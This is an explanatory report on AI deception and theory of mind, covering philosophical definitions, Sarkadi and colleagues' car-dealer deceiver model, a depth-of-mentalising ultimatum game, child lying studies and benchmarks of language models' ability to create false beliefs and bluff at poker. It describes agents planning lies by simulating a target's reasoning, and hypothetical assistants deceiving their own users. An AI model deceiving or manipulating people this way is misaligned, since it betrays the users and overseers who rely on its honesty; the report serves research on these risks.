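# The ethical risks of machines that model other minds and intend to deceive them

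## What does it mean for a machine to model a mind and to intend to deceive it?

Machine deception occurs when a computer system leads a person or another computer system to believe something false because the false belief serves a goal. To deceive well, a system needs a reason to deceive and some model of its target's mind, meaning a record of what the target knows and wants that is good enough to predict how the target will take a given statement. *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) describes the future implications of a machine with both as "dark from an ethical perspective".

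That judgement draws on several fields. Philosophers have argued about the definition of lying since Augustine, psychologists have tested how children reason about other people's beliefs, and the people who build software agents (programs that choose actions to reach a goal) began to study deception around 2000. These fields do not all use the key terms in the same way.

### Theory of mind

Theory of mind, or mind-modelling, is the ability to represent what another party believes, wants or intends, and to predict its behaviour from that. The standard test comes from developmental psychology. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in one cupboard and leaves the room. While he is away, someone moves it to another. The child taking the test has to say where Maxi will look when he comes back.

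An adult sees at once that Maxi will go to the first cupboard. To give that answer, the adult has to distinguish where the chocolate is from where Maxi thinks it is, and predict his behaviour from what he thinks. The test works only if Maxi's belief is false. If nobody had moved the chocolate, a child could answer correctly by pointing to it, without thinking about Maxi's mind.

Wimmer and Perner (1983), in *Beliefs about Beliefs*, tested children aged three to nine with two stories of this kind. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, while 57% of four- to six-year-olds and 86% of six- to nine-year-olds did. Forgetting does not explain most of the failures, because when four- to six-year-olds pointed to the wrong place, they still remembered where the object had started in about 80% of cases.

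In the next part of each story, the character wanted either to tell a friend where the object was or to mislead a rival. Maxi wrongly believes the chocolate is still in the first cupboard, so to mislead his rival he will send him to the second, where it really is, and to help a friend he will send the friend to the first, which is now empty. Children who had passed the first question got this right 85% of the time, whatever their age. They understood that a deceiver acts on his own beliefs, which may be false.

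According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children everywhere develop the ability to model other minds along much the same path, usually in the preschool years, and the timing affects their friendships, how they persuade people and how they lie. So the ability is not sinister in itself, since a child can use it to work out what a friend needs to be told as well as what would fool them.

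Beliefs can be about other beliefs, and researchers count the nesting in orders. Suppose Anna is planning a surprise party for Ben. "Ben believes nothing is happening on Friday" is a first-order thought about his mind. Now Ben finds an invitation and keeps quiet about it. If Anna learns of this, she can think "Ben believes that I believe he doesn't know", which is second order, and only that thought lets her predict that he will put on a show of surprise when the lights go on. Children manage the second-order version of the test about two years after the first. (Some papers start counting from a different point, so the same thought can carry a different number.)

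The definition does not require a machine to be conscious. A program meets it by keeping a record of someone's beliefs that can differ from its own record of the facts, and by using the record of beliefs to predict what the person will do. Sarkadi and colleagues wrote such records by hand as logical statements. It takes experiments to find out whether a large language model, an AI system trained on text to produce text, does something equivalent.

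### Deception and its neighbours

A car sale, an example Sarkadi and colleagues also use, is enough to distinguish the terms. A buyer asks a seller whether a used car is safe, but its brakes are failing.

| The seller's answer | What the seller believes | What the seller is after | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it's safe." | The brakes are failing | A buyer who thinks the car is safe | Lying |
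| "It passed its inspection in March." (True) | The brakes have gone since March | A buyer who thinks the car is safe | Deception without a lie |
| "Safest car on the lot." | Nothing either way, having never looked | Sounding like someone who knows cars | Bullshit |
| "You'd drive your children home in that old thing tonight?" | The buyer frightens easily | A signature before the buyer thinks it over | Manipulation |
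| "Yes, it's safe." | The car is safe, because a mechanic said so | An answer to the question | Honest error |

Deception means intentionally causing someone to believe something that the deceiver thinks is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a similar definition as the traditional one. Deception requires success, so a seller whom the buyer sees through has only tried to deceive. Lying is saying something one believes is false so that the listener will believe it. A lie can fail to convince the listener, and the statement can turn out to be true. For example, a seller who thinks a car's brakes are failing but says "it's safe" has lied even if a mechanic quietly replaced the brakes last night and the buyer ends up with a true belief about the car.

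Deception does not require a false statement. Philosophers call the answer about the March inspection a palter, a truthful remark meant to suggest something untrue. The seller can also deceive without saying anything, by painting over the rust. Or suppose he wants to keep the best car for a cousin and knows that this buyer thinks he is a crook. He can truthfully say that it is the best car he has, expecting the buyer to conclude the opposite. This double bluff depends on what the buyer thinks the seller is trying to do. A fact-checker going through the seller's sentences would find nothing false in either the palter or the double bluff.

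The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986) made "bullshit" a technical term. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to steer the listener away from it. When bullshit counts as deception is open to dispute. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man who has no idea what condition a bridge is in convinces a woman that it is safe, and he turns out to be wrong. He has deceived her on the philosopher Thomas Carson's definition, for which it is enough that he did not believe what he told her, but not on the definition used here, which requires that he believed it was false.

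Manipulation is the hardest of these to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts existing accounts into influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure short of coercion, and finds serious problems with each. Accounts that stress hidden influence cover an advertiser who exploits an unnoticed bias, but not nagging and guilt trips, which people notice. Accounts that stress trickery often treat deception as one kind of manipulation, but they also have trouble explaining nagging, which need not create a false belief. To cover all these cases, this report defines manipulation as influencing someone by bypassing their reasoning or exploiting weaknesses in it, with or without creating a false belief. Giving the buyer the full inspection report and arguing from it would be ordinary persuasion.

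Philosophers disagree about whether someone can deceive by honest error. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), writing about social robots, hold that a person who thinks a robot has feelings and cares about them is being deceived, even if nobody set out to create the belief. This broader usage makes sense if the aim is to prevent harm, since bad brakes fail whatever the seller intended. The narrower usage, which requires intent, separates errors that stop once corrected from deception that may continue. An honest seller who learns of the mechanic's mistake will stop giving false assurances, but a seller who intends the false belief has a reason to find another way to create it. The worry about machines concerns this second kind of behaviour.

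Here, a machine "intends" an effect in a functional sense if it chooses an act because of that effect and would choose differently if the act did not have it. Observers ascribe this kind of intention from the machine's behaviour. Suppose a sales program mentions a car's March inspection to buyers, but drops the subject with those who know that the inspection proves nothing about the brakes today. The program was evidently mentioning the inspection to make the other buyers believe that it does. Whether this is intention in the full human sense is a separate question.

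### Where the worry came from

The idea of a deceiving machine dates from near the beginning of artificial intelligence research. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The woman tries to help the interrogator, while the man tries to cause a wrong identification. He might say, for example, that his longest strands of hair are about nine inches long. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part.

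In Turing's imitation game, the machine takes over the man's role and his goal of deceiving the interrogator, and its success depends on how often the interrogator decides wrongly. One of Turing's sample questions asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The reply comes after about 30 seconds and is 105621, which is 100 too low. A person would be slow and might well make a mistake, so a computer that answered instantly and correctly would give itself away. The machine's motive to deceive came from the rules of the game and lasted only as long as the game, and Turing did not present it as a warning.

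Half a century later, the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi found motives for deception outside the game, in ordinary jobs. In *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other*, published in journal form as *Artificial liars* (2000), he expected fraudulent agents, but also agents that deceive for respectable reasons. A database that guards secrets may have to give an unauthorised user a wrong answer or a cover story. An agent bidding in an online auction should not offer the most its owner would pay. A personal assistant might shade the truth to protect its user from a short-sighted choice, much as a doctor says little about side effects to avoid discouraging a patient.

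These examples do not support the word "necessarily" equally well. The cover story plants a false belief, but a bidder that withholds its top price only keeps the other side ignorant, which many philosophers would not count as deception. The examples also differ in who is deceived. Drawing on Castelfranchi's work, Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023) distinguish three forms in *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*: an agent may deceive on behalf of the person it works for, deceive autonomously, or deceive the person it works for. The assistant is an example of the third, and its user may never discover the deception.

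Castelfranchi and Tan (2002) argued in *The Role of Trust and Deception in Virtual Societies* that artificial agents that deal with people must be able to reason about whether those people are trustworthy or deceptive. An agent that can detect deception has some of the abilities it would need to deceive.

The 2019 paper combined Castelfranchi's reasons to deceive with theory of mind. Sarkadi and colleagues define deception much as above, but add that the deceiver has some further goal, and they require the deceiver to have a model of the target's mind. If a buyer reaches a false belief but the seller never worked out how the buyer would reason, they attribute the result to something like chance, not deception. They do not argue for the ethical claim at length. They state it in the abstract, name the threat to trust between humans and artificial agents in the introduction, and spend most of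 the rest of the paper building and running the model. The claim is best read as a conjecture, and the case for or against it has to come largely from other work.

### Ability and motive, together and apart

A machine can have the ability to model minds without a motive to deceive, or the reverse, and it can have both or neither.

A machine can cause false beliefs without modeling a mind or intending to deceive. For example, a website that shows safety ratings from an out-of-date file will mislead all buyers in the same way until someone replaces the file.

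A machine can model a mind without intending to deceive it. A good tutoring program, for example, works out which misconception lies behind a pupil's wrong answer and explains accordingly. In the car sale, an assistant like this would notice that the buyer takes "inspected" to mean "repaired" and clear up the confusion.

The disputed case is a machine that has a motive to deceive but cannot model other minds. For example, a sales program rewarded for every car sold may learn by trial and error to call every car safe, because that sells cars, even if it has no representation of buyers. Heather Roff, then an analyst at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, argued in IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception* (2020) that intent in the full sense requires a theory of mind, but that agents without one can still learn to hide resources or give false information when this serves their goals. Under Sarkadi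 and colleagues' precondition, such behaviour would not count as deception. The behaviour is crude either way, because the program tells a mechanic exactly what it tells a first-time buyer, though the mechanic is harder to fool.

A machine with both would treat the two customers differently. One of the invented stories that Sarkadi, Mei and Awad showed survey participants describes a marketing machine that never gives out false information. It predicts a mistake that most people will make about a fraction, and builds a profitable advertisement that leads customers to a false belief through that mistake.

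## How does a model of someone's mind make deception work?

An advertisement that relies on a customer's mistake works only if its maker can predict what the customer will conclude from it. Sarkadi and colleagues built a model for making this kind of prediction. It has two software agents, a deceiver called Donald and his interrogator, Ivan. In their worked example, Donald is a car dealer and Ivan is thinking of buying a BMW from him.

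### What Donald works out before he answers

Donald believes that the BMW is unsafe and that nobody should buy it. He also believes that Ivan doesn't know whether the car is safe, and that Ivan reasons by the rule "if a car is safe, buy it". Donald wants Ivan to conclude that he should buy the BMW.

Ivan asks whether the car is safe. Donald can answer yes or no, and he tests both answers on his model of Ivan before replying.

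Donald first considers telling the truth. He supposes that Ivan hears "it isn't safe" and believes it, so he adds "the BMW is not safe" to his list of Ivan's beliefs. He finds nothing on the list that would then lead Ivan to buy the car, so this answer fails. Next he tries "it's safe". With "the BMW is safe" on the list, Ivan's rule produces "buy the BMW". That matches the goal, so Donald keeps the answer.

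The design draws on two accounts of how people understand one another. According to "theory-theory", people hold a set of assumptions about what others believe. According to "simulation theory", they put themselves in the other person's place and work through that person's reasoning. Donald's list of Ivan's beliefs comes from theory-theory, and the trial runs come from simulation theory.

The search tests where an answer will lead Ivan, not whether the answer is true. In this sale the answer that works is a lie, but Sarkadi and colleagues point out that with other starting beliefs, someone could attempt to deceive by telling the truth. If Ivan also believed that any car that passed its inspection in March is safe, Donald could reach his goal with the truthful remark about the inspection, and he would find it by the same steps.

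If Donald's model of Ivan lacked the rule about safe cars, Donald could not predict what Ivan would conclude from either answer, and the procedure would pick one at random. Ivan might still end up with a false belief, but Donald would have had no reason to expect it.

### Whether the lie is worth trying

Donald does not tell every lie that could work. He first estimates his chance of success:

chance of success = Ivan's trust × Donald's communicative skill × Donald's confidence in his model of Ivan

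Trust is the degree to which Ivan believes what Donald tells him. Communicative skill here means only how well Donald can read Ivan's trust. Confidence is how sure Donald is that Ivan reasons the way the model describes. In the car sale all three are 0.8, so the estimate is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

Sarkadi and colleagues give their deceivers one of two temperaments. A reckless deceiver goes ahead if the estimate is at least 0.25, and a cautious one holds out for 0.75. The dealer in the example is reckless, so he says that the car is safe. A cautious dealer with the same numbers would have told the truth. Ivan has a threshold too. He is sceptical, which means that he believes Donald only if his trust is at least 0.75. At 0.8 it is, so he believes the answer and decides to buy. (Below 0.75 he would have assumed the opposite of whatever Donald said, so even an honest answer could have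 misled him.)

The formula multiplies numbers no greater than 1, so the result cannot exceed the smallest of them. A dealer whom everyone trusts, and who reads that trust perfectly, would still score only 0.7 if he were 70% sure how his customer reasons. At that score, a cautious dealer would stay honest. If the three factors are equal, a cautious dealer will lie only once each reaches about 0.91. In this model, better knowledge of the target's mind increases the number of lies worth telling.

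Multiplying the factors also assumes that they are independent, so that success on one doesn't change the chance of success on the others. In a real sale they would probably be linked, since a dealer who has misjudged how Ivan reasons may well have misjudged how far Ivan trusts him. Suppose each 0.8 is the chance that one part of the plan goes right. If the three parts always succeed or fail together, the whole plan succeeds 80% of the time, and the cautious dealer should lie. If only one part ever fails at a time, the three 20% risks add up to 60%, and the plan succeeds 40% of the time. The reckless dealer lies in either case, but the cautious dealer's decision depends on how the factors are linked, which the formula leaves out.

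The values of 0.8 are illustrative. Sarkadi and colleagues offer no method for measuring trust, skill or confidence, saying that this would have changed the focus of their paper. They implemented the model in Jason, a programming language for software agents that labels each belief with its source, so Ivan's program would record "safe" and note the seller as the source. The working program shows that the steps work together, but experiments would be needed to find out how often a real buyer would be deceived.

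### When one side models more deeply than the other

Donald can simulate Ivan's reasoning to its end, but Ivan cannot simulate Donald's. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), which Sarkadi co-wrote, examines the effects of this kind of inequality over repeated encounters.

Agents can be ranked by "depth of mentalising". An agent at depth −1 models nobody and treats the other player's moves as part of the environment. Above that, each agent can model players one level below itself. An agent at depth 0 tries to work out what kind of depth −1 player it is facing, and assumes that this player has no model of it. An agent at depth 1 can represent what a depth-0 player believes, so depth 1 is the lowest level at which an agent can think "she believes p".

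An agent cannot model players whose depth of reasoning about other minds equals or exceeds its own. Suppose a depth-0 agent tried to represent a depth-1 opponent, whose mind contains a model of the agent. The agent's model of the opponent would have to include the agent's own beliefs about the opponent, which are what it is trying to work out. If the agent adds enough levels to cope, it becomes a depth-2 agent, and a depth-3 opponent would pose the same problem. Alon and colleagues trace this limit to the logical problems that arise when a reasoner must contain a full model of itself.

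As the paper acknowledges, people sometimes act on a suspicion that someone is deceiving them even when they don't understand how. The strict limit therefore applies to formal agents that choose among a fixed set of explanations, and to people only as far as they reason this way.

Alon and colleagues set four conditions for a deceptive strategy:

- The deceiver expects to do at least as well by misleading the target as by any other strategy.
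- For some part of the interaction, the target thinks a false account of the deceiver at least as probable as the true one.
- The false belief leads the target to act in a way that benefits the deceiver and that the target would regret if it could see through the trick.
- The deceiver models more deeply than the target, which keeps the target from recognising what is going on.

These conditions are narrower than the ordinary idea of deception. A white lie that leaves its target better off fails the regret condition, and a successful bluff between two equally sophisticated poker players fails the depth condition. The target's false belief here is also specifically about who it is dealing with, whereas Ivan's is about a car.

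The paper's main illustration is a computer simulation of a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender gets one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as offered. Otherwise, both get nothing.

The receiver is at depth 0 and knows of three kinds of sender. One makes random offers. The other two are bargainers, one of which insists on keeping at least a tenth of the money and the other at least half. Bargainers open with offers close to zero but raise them when the receiver refuses, so the receiver gains by refusing. Refusing a random sender has no effect on its next offer, so the best response is to accept everything. The receiver therefore has to work out which kind of sender it is facing. It does this quickly against simple senders at depth −1, and it gets the bargainers to raise their offers as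 far as they will go.

A depth-1 sender can simulate all of this reasoning. It is also a bargainer, but it opens with a fairly high offer, which a bargainer would rarely do. Suppose, for illustration, that a bargainer opens by offering half the money once in 100 games. A random sender has 11 possible offers, from nothing to everything, so it offers half about once in 11 games. One such offer therefore multiplies the odds that the sender is random rather than a bargainer by about nine.

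The sender then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver keeps accepting because it thinks the sender is probably random, in which case low offers are as likely as high ones and punishing them would achieve nothing. In the simulation shown in the paper, the receiver rated "random" as the most probable explanation throughout the game. The sender recovered in later rounds what it had given up with its generous first offer. On average, it kept 40% more than the receiver expected when the receiver was the kind that insists on a tenth, and 70% more when the receiver was the kind that insists on half.

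The receiver lost because the true explanation, a bargainer imitating a random sender, was not among the possibilities it could consider. It updated its beliefs by the standard rules of probability and knew exactly how each of the three kinds of sender it considered behaves. But evidence could only shift its confidence among those three, so a longer game would not have led it to the truth.

The simulated deceiver had advantages that a real one would lack. It could reproduce the receiver's reasoning exactly, which amounts to setting Donald's confidence in his model at 1. It could also pass as a random sender, because the game included them. Alon and colleagues argue that a deceiver could instead imitate any other kind of player that the receiver treats better than it would treat a known deceiver. The deceived receiver earns less than it expects, and their proposed defence uses that discrepancy.

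### Training young children to model minds

The programmers of both models decided that mind-modelling would cause the deception. Experiments with children are a more independent test, because psychologists can train some children to think about other people's beliefs and then see whether those children lie more.

Ding and colleagues (2015), in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, studied three-year-olds in China using a hiding game. A child hid a candy in one of two cups while the experimenter closed her eyes. She then asked where it was and chose the cup the child named. If she found the candy, she kept it. Otherwise, the child kept it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, the study used 42 children who never lied in ten rounds. They had a motive to lie from the start, since telling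 the truth lost them the candy every time.

The researchers then randomly assigned the children to two groups. One had six sessions of theory-of-mind tasks, including false-belief tests like the one about Maxi's chocolate, and the other had six sessions about physical concepts. About two weeks after the first game, the children played again. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo reports in Jefferson Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015) that children with theory-of-mind training lied in about six rounds out of ten, and the others in fewer than two.

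A child who pointed to a cup at random would mislead the experimenter in five rounds out of ten on average, so six is weak evidence of skill on its own. The gap between the groups is better evidence, because both wanted the candy and had played before, but only one had practised reasoning about beliefs. The effect also lasted more than a month, which the researchers took as a sign that the children had not simply memorised what they learned in training.

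The experiment shows that improving children's theory of mind makes them lie more, which is a weaker claim than Lombrozo's conclusion that a basic theory of mind is a prerequisite for verbal deception. To show that children cannot lie without it, the researchers would have needed children who lacked the ability and never lied, but some children in the comparison group began to lie. They may have picked up enough theory of mind on their own in those two weeks, or learned from losing.

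A later study, *Young children discover how to deceive in 10 days* (2018), looked at what children can learn from losing. Children just under three played a similar game ten times a day for ten days, with no theory-of-mind training. At first they showed little or no ability to deceive, but by the tenth day most had discovered how and were deceiving systematically to win. Heyman, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, who worked on the study, writes that some children discovered how to deceive on the first day, while others were still losing at the end. Quartz's *Psychologists say kids with the skills to succeed in life are better at lying too* reports that the slowest group was lying only 41% of the time when the study finished.

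The children who learned to lie fastest scored highest on theory of mind and on cognitive control, which Heyman describes as the ability to stop oneself from blurting out the truth. So a child can learn to lie by failing repeatedly, and a child who understands other minds needs fewer failures.

Outside these experiments the link is weaker. *Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14 and found a correlation of 0.23 between theory of mind and lying. This means that about 5% of the variation in lying (0.23 squared) is associated with differences in theory of mind. Whether a child lies also depends on many other things, including whether the child wants to. Training can therefore have a large effect in a game that rewards lying even if the correlation across ordinary children is small.

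Theory of mind also helps people tell well-meant lies. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, worked with 66 nine- and ten-year-olds who had not told a polite lie after receiving a disappointing gift. Once a week for four weeks, about half of them read and discussed stories involving misunderstandings, persuasion, a double bluff and a joke, and answered questions about what one character thought another was thinking. The rest read stories about physical events. Two weeks after the last session, the children who had discussed characters' thoughts were more likely to tell a polite lie about the gift. Six months later the effect had faded. The training helped the children lie, and the situation determined whether they did so to win something or to spare someone's feelings.

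### Can anything deceive without a theory of mind?

Sarkadi and colleagues hold that deception doesn't work without a model of the target's mind, since they attribute to chance any false belief that the deceiver did not work out in advance. But an action can mislead reliably without any such model, and nature has many examples.

Some moths have wings that look like bark, so a bird looking straight at one sees a tree trunk. Over many generations, birds ate the moths that stood out, and the pattern spread because it misleads birds. The moth has no representation of what birds believe. It also cannot adjust its color if soot blackens the trunk and makes its pale wings easy to see. It therefore lacks even a functional intention to deceive.

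Mimicry works the same way, and it causes some difficulty for Alon and colleagues. They describe a parasite that passes itself off as an ant to steal food from a colony, and suggest that the guards could catch it by noticing that it feasts and does no work. They say the victim faces a "manipulation", although such a parasite presumably does not reason about what ants believe. Yet they also conclude that theory of mind is the necessary mechanism for deception as they define it. That conclusion follows largely from their definition, since one of its four conditions requires the deceiver to model more deeply than its target.

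Their ultimatum game also contains a borderline case. When the depth-0 receiver faces a simple bargainer, it refuses low offers until the bargainer raises them. Alon and colleagues count this as deception because, they say, the receiver plants "false-beliefs" in the bargainer's "mind" (their quotation marks). But the bargainer does not model anyone. It keeps a record of which offers are worth making, and the receiver exploits how that record changes. To do this, the receiver has to predict how the bargainer will react, but it does not need to represent the bargainer as having beliefs about anyone.

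Young children raise a similar problem. In *The early deception survey (EDS)* (Hoicka, Prouten and Matthews, 2026), parents reported 16 types of deception in children under 47 months, the earliest at 8 months, years before children typically pass the false-belief test. Parents may read too much into a baby's behavior, so the earliest reports deserve caution. But two- and three-year-olds clearly do mislead people, and they may do so with something simpler than a grasp of false belief.

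Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, provide some evidence about what that might be. They tested 97 children three times, about four months apart, starting at an average age of just under four. Two abilities predicted how the children's lying developed, knowing that other people can want different things and knowing that someone who has not seen a thing may not know about it. Understanding false beliefs, which is more complex, did not predict it. The simpler abilities could be enough for the candy game, because a child who realises that the experimenter doesn't know where the candy is, and will go where she is told, can win without thinking any further about the experimenter's beliefs. Donald's plan also begins with Ivan's ignorance, but Donald then has to work out what Ivan will infer.

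The hardest case is behaviour learned by trial and error, as when the sales program learned to call every car safe. Unlike the moth, the program can change, because further training would replace the phrase if it stopped working. In that sense the program says "safe" because of the effect. But the effect that shapes its behaviour is the sale, and the program has no record of the false belief that leads the buyer to buy.

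Suppose a scrap dealer comes in looking for unsafe cars because they are cheap. The program would call the BMW safe, as it always does, and lose the sale. But Donald's model of the scrap dealer would contain a different rule, "if a car is unsafe, buy it", so the same search that led him to lie to Ivan would lead him to tell the truth.

More training could narrow this gap. If the program met enough mechanics, scrap dealers and first-time buyers, it would sell more cars by keeping track of what each of them knows and wants. Once it used its record of their beliefs to predict their behaviour, it would have a theory of mind, even though nobody had programmed one. The change could be gradual, with no obvious point at which a set of sales tricks became a model of the buyer.

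Something can therefore mislead without a theory of mind, and on a loose reading of "intend" it can even deceive. But it lacks the ability to get a new case right the first time. Children in the ten-day study could lose dozens of rounds before they found the trick, and a program that learns only from sales has to lose some sales, each of which gives customers a chance to notice. Donald can prepare a lie for someone he has never met if his assumptions about that person are correct. The double bluff depends even more on those assumptions, because the truthful praise that puts off a suspicious buyer would sell the car to anyone who trusted the seller.

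## Can current AI systems model the minds of the people they deal with?

Sarkadi and colleagues gave Donald a list of Ivan's beliefs. A large language model has to infer a person's beliefs from what that person writes and from what it learned about people in training. To deceive as Donald does, it must then use what it has inferred to choose what to say. Researchers have mostly tested these two abilities separately, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

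The early dispute was about false-belief stories like the one about Maxi's chocolate. Michal Kosinski had an assistant who didn't know his hypothesis write forty new ones, and the language model GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to such stories could make models fail. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, the older GPT-3.5 failed to infer that the person would know what was inside. Natalie Shapira and colleagues also suspected that models relied on shortcuts. But James Strachan and colleagues then found that GPT-4 matched adults on false beliefs and did better than them on irony, and Winnie Street and colleagues reported adult-level scores on questions about what one person thinks another believes, extended through several people. Keller and Eisenmann (2026),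 in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review much of this dispute and include a reply to Ullman, that many of the errors disappear if the story says people can see through a transparent bag.

### Answering questions about what someone believes

A question can mention many minds without testing whether the reader can track what each one believes. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four watched someone move the cake, and each knows that the others were watching, the answer is the cake's actual location. *Beyond Belief Nesting* also examines the test that Street and colleagues had used, and finds that above its third level, none of the statements depended on a separate event for each mind it named.

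They then wrote 1,000 questions in which every layer does depend on a different event, and tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on them. The table shows the percentage of questions the models answered correctly without reasoning first.

| Model | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order | Fifth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
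| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

People also found the questions hard. In a small pilot with three stories, participants answered a third of the questions correctly overall, and about 9% of the fourth- and fifth-order questions. But they could not reread the stories while answering, so their scores are not a fair baseline for the models.

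Letting the models reason before answering raised their average at fourth order from 20% to 60.5%. It rose to 83.2% when the model only recorded who had seen each event and who knew about it, and an ordinary program worked out the answer from those records. This resembles Donald's arrangement, except that here the model writes the records itself. A developer can therefore get around much of the weakness at higher orders without a better model.

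Many lies do not require higher-order thoughts. Donald's lie about the BMW requires only first-order thoughts. The double bluff requires second-order thoughts, and even GPT-6 Sol got more than a third of second-order questions wrong when it answered immediately.

### Acting on what someone believes

Knowing what people believe is of little use to a deceiver who cannot predict how they will act on it. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, identified characters' mental states correctly 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Such a model might recognise that a buyer doesn't know a car's brakes are failing, yet predict that he will refuse to drive it. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50%, so the model was probably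 predicting from the facts instead of from the character's beliefs. Reminding it of the character's mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%.

Larger models do much better, even when the task is to create a false belief. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the false-belief test. They told a model what a character should end up believing and let it arrange events to produce that belief. The model could send characters in and out of rooms, move objects and change the objects' settings, but it could not tell anyone anything.

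If the goal is to make Liam believe the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby, the model can put the machine in the kitchen while he is there, send him out, and then move it to the lobby. Other tasks combined up to three such goals, or required one character to have a false belief about what another believes. In those tasks, the model had to plan who would see each move.

GPT-5 completed 350 of the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, or about 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 209 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 148, while two small, older Claude models completed one between them. Forty people who did the tasks with a click-and-drag display scored between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They had first passed two simple versions of the task, so they were not a random sample. GPT-5 also succeeded in 74 cases where it had failed a question-and-answer version of the same task, which suggests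 that quizzes about beliefs can underestimate a model's ability to use information about beliefs.

People and models both found true beliefs easier to create than false ones. To create a true belief, the planner only has to let the character see what happened, but to create a false one, it must also hide what happened next. Slater and colleagues call this a positive sign for safety, though they note that the difference was much smaller for GPT-5. The characters in their simulation went wherever the model sent them and never became suspicious. The researchers set every goal, so the results concern what the models can do, not whether they would choose to deceive.

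GPT-5 could track what each character had seen because it had arranged the events itself, but a deceiver dealing with a stranger has to find out what the stranger knows. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, could do this. The persuader had to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about the proposals. Two particular facts would win the target over, but revealing everything would lead it to choose a different proposal. The target was a program that chose strictly by its own preferences. It truthfully answered questions about its knowledge and preferences but volunteered no information.

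When o3 could see what the target knew and wanted, it succeeded 65% of the time, against 22% for human persuaders. When it had to find this out by asking, it succeeded only 6% of the time, about the rate expected from revealing facts at random, while people succeeded 29% of the time. People asked more questions than o3 did (6.1 per game against 4.7) and revealed fewer than half as many facts (2.5 against 5.3). So o3 could do something like Donald's simulation when given the list of beliefs, but it was bad at compiling that list itself. Moore and colleagues caution that the cause might be a general weakness in planning over several steps.

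Other games suggest that newer models are better at working out an opponent during play. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had people and models play a version of rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at three depths. GPT-5 adjusted its own depth to suit each program and did better than the people. In a second game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 did about as well as people. GPT-4.1 did much worse until the researchers prompted it to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, after which it also matched people. Like the reminder given to Llama, this prompt improved performance without changing the model.

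Models do worse when several must work together. In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated house where each saw only part of what was happening and could send few messages. None of the seven models completed any hard task in all three attempts, though on average they correctly answered 45% of direct questions about what their partners knew. The researchers had built the hard tasks largely from examples that earlier models had failed, so low scores were likely. On the easier set, Gemini-Pro completed the task in 39.2% of attempts but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions. A model may be able to say what a partner knows, or act on it, without being able to do both.

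### Learning an opponent's habits

A model can learn from repeated meetings with the same person if it can store what it learns. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 play Texas Hold'em poker against one another in 20 sessions, nearly all 100 hands long. In half of the sessions, the agents could keep notes between hands. Half of the agents with notes and half of those without had a strategy guide.

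All four groups bluffed, in the simple sense of raising with weak cards, in 14% to 25% of hands. Lin and Hou separately counted bluffs that an agent made because its model of the opponent predicted a fold. One agent wrote that a player "folds to aggression on the turn" (after the fourth shared card is dealt). It later raised with a weak hand in three consecutive betting rounds and forced a fold. These model-based bluffs appeared in 18.2% of hands when agents had both notes and the guide, in 11.6% when they had only notes, and in none when they had no notes.

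The zero is weak evidence, because Lin and Hou judged how well the agents modelled their opponents by reading the notes, and agents without notes had almost no way to score. Of the 56 descriptions of opponents in the notes, 55.4% pointed in the right direction, which is not clearly better than chance. All the players were copies of one model, so there may have been few differences to notice.

Lin and Hou also say that the behaviour emerged without prompting, but the agents without a strategy guide had instructions to track their opponents. Some evidence suggests that the notes influenced play. After an agent first described an opponent, its play against that opponent changed about twice as much as play did at arbitrary points for agents without notes, though one statistical test did not confirm the effect. The experiment provides better evidence that agents will use a model of an opponent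 to deceive, in a game whose rules reward deception, than it does that their models were correct.

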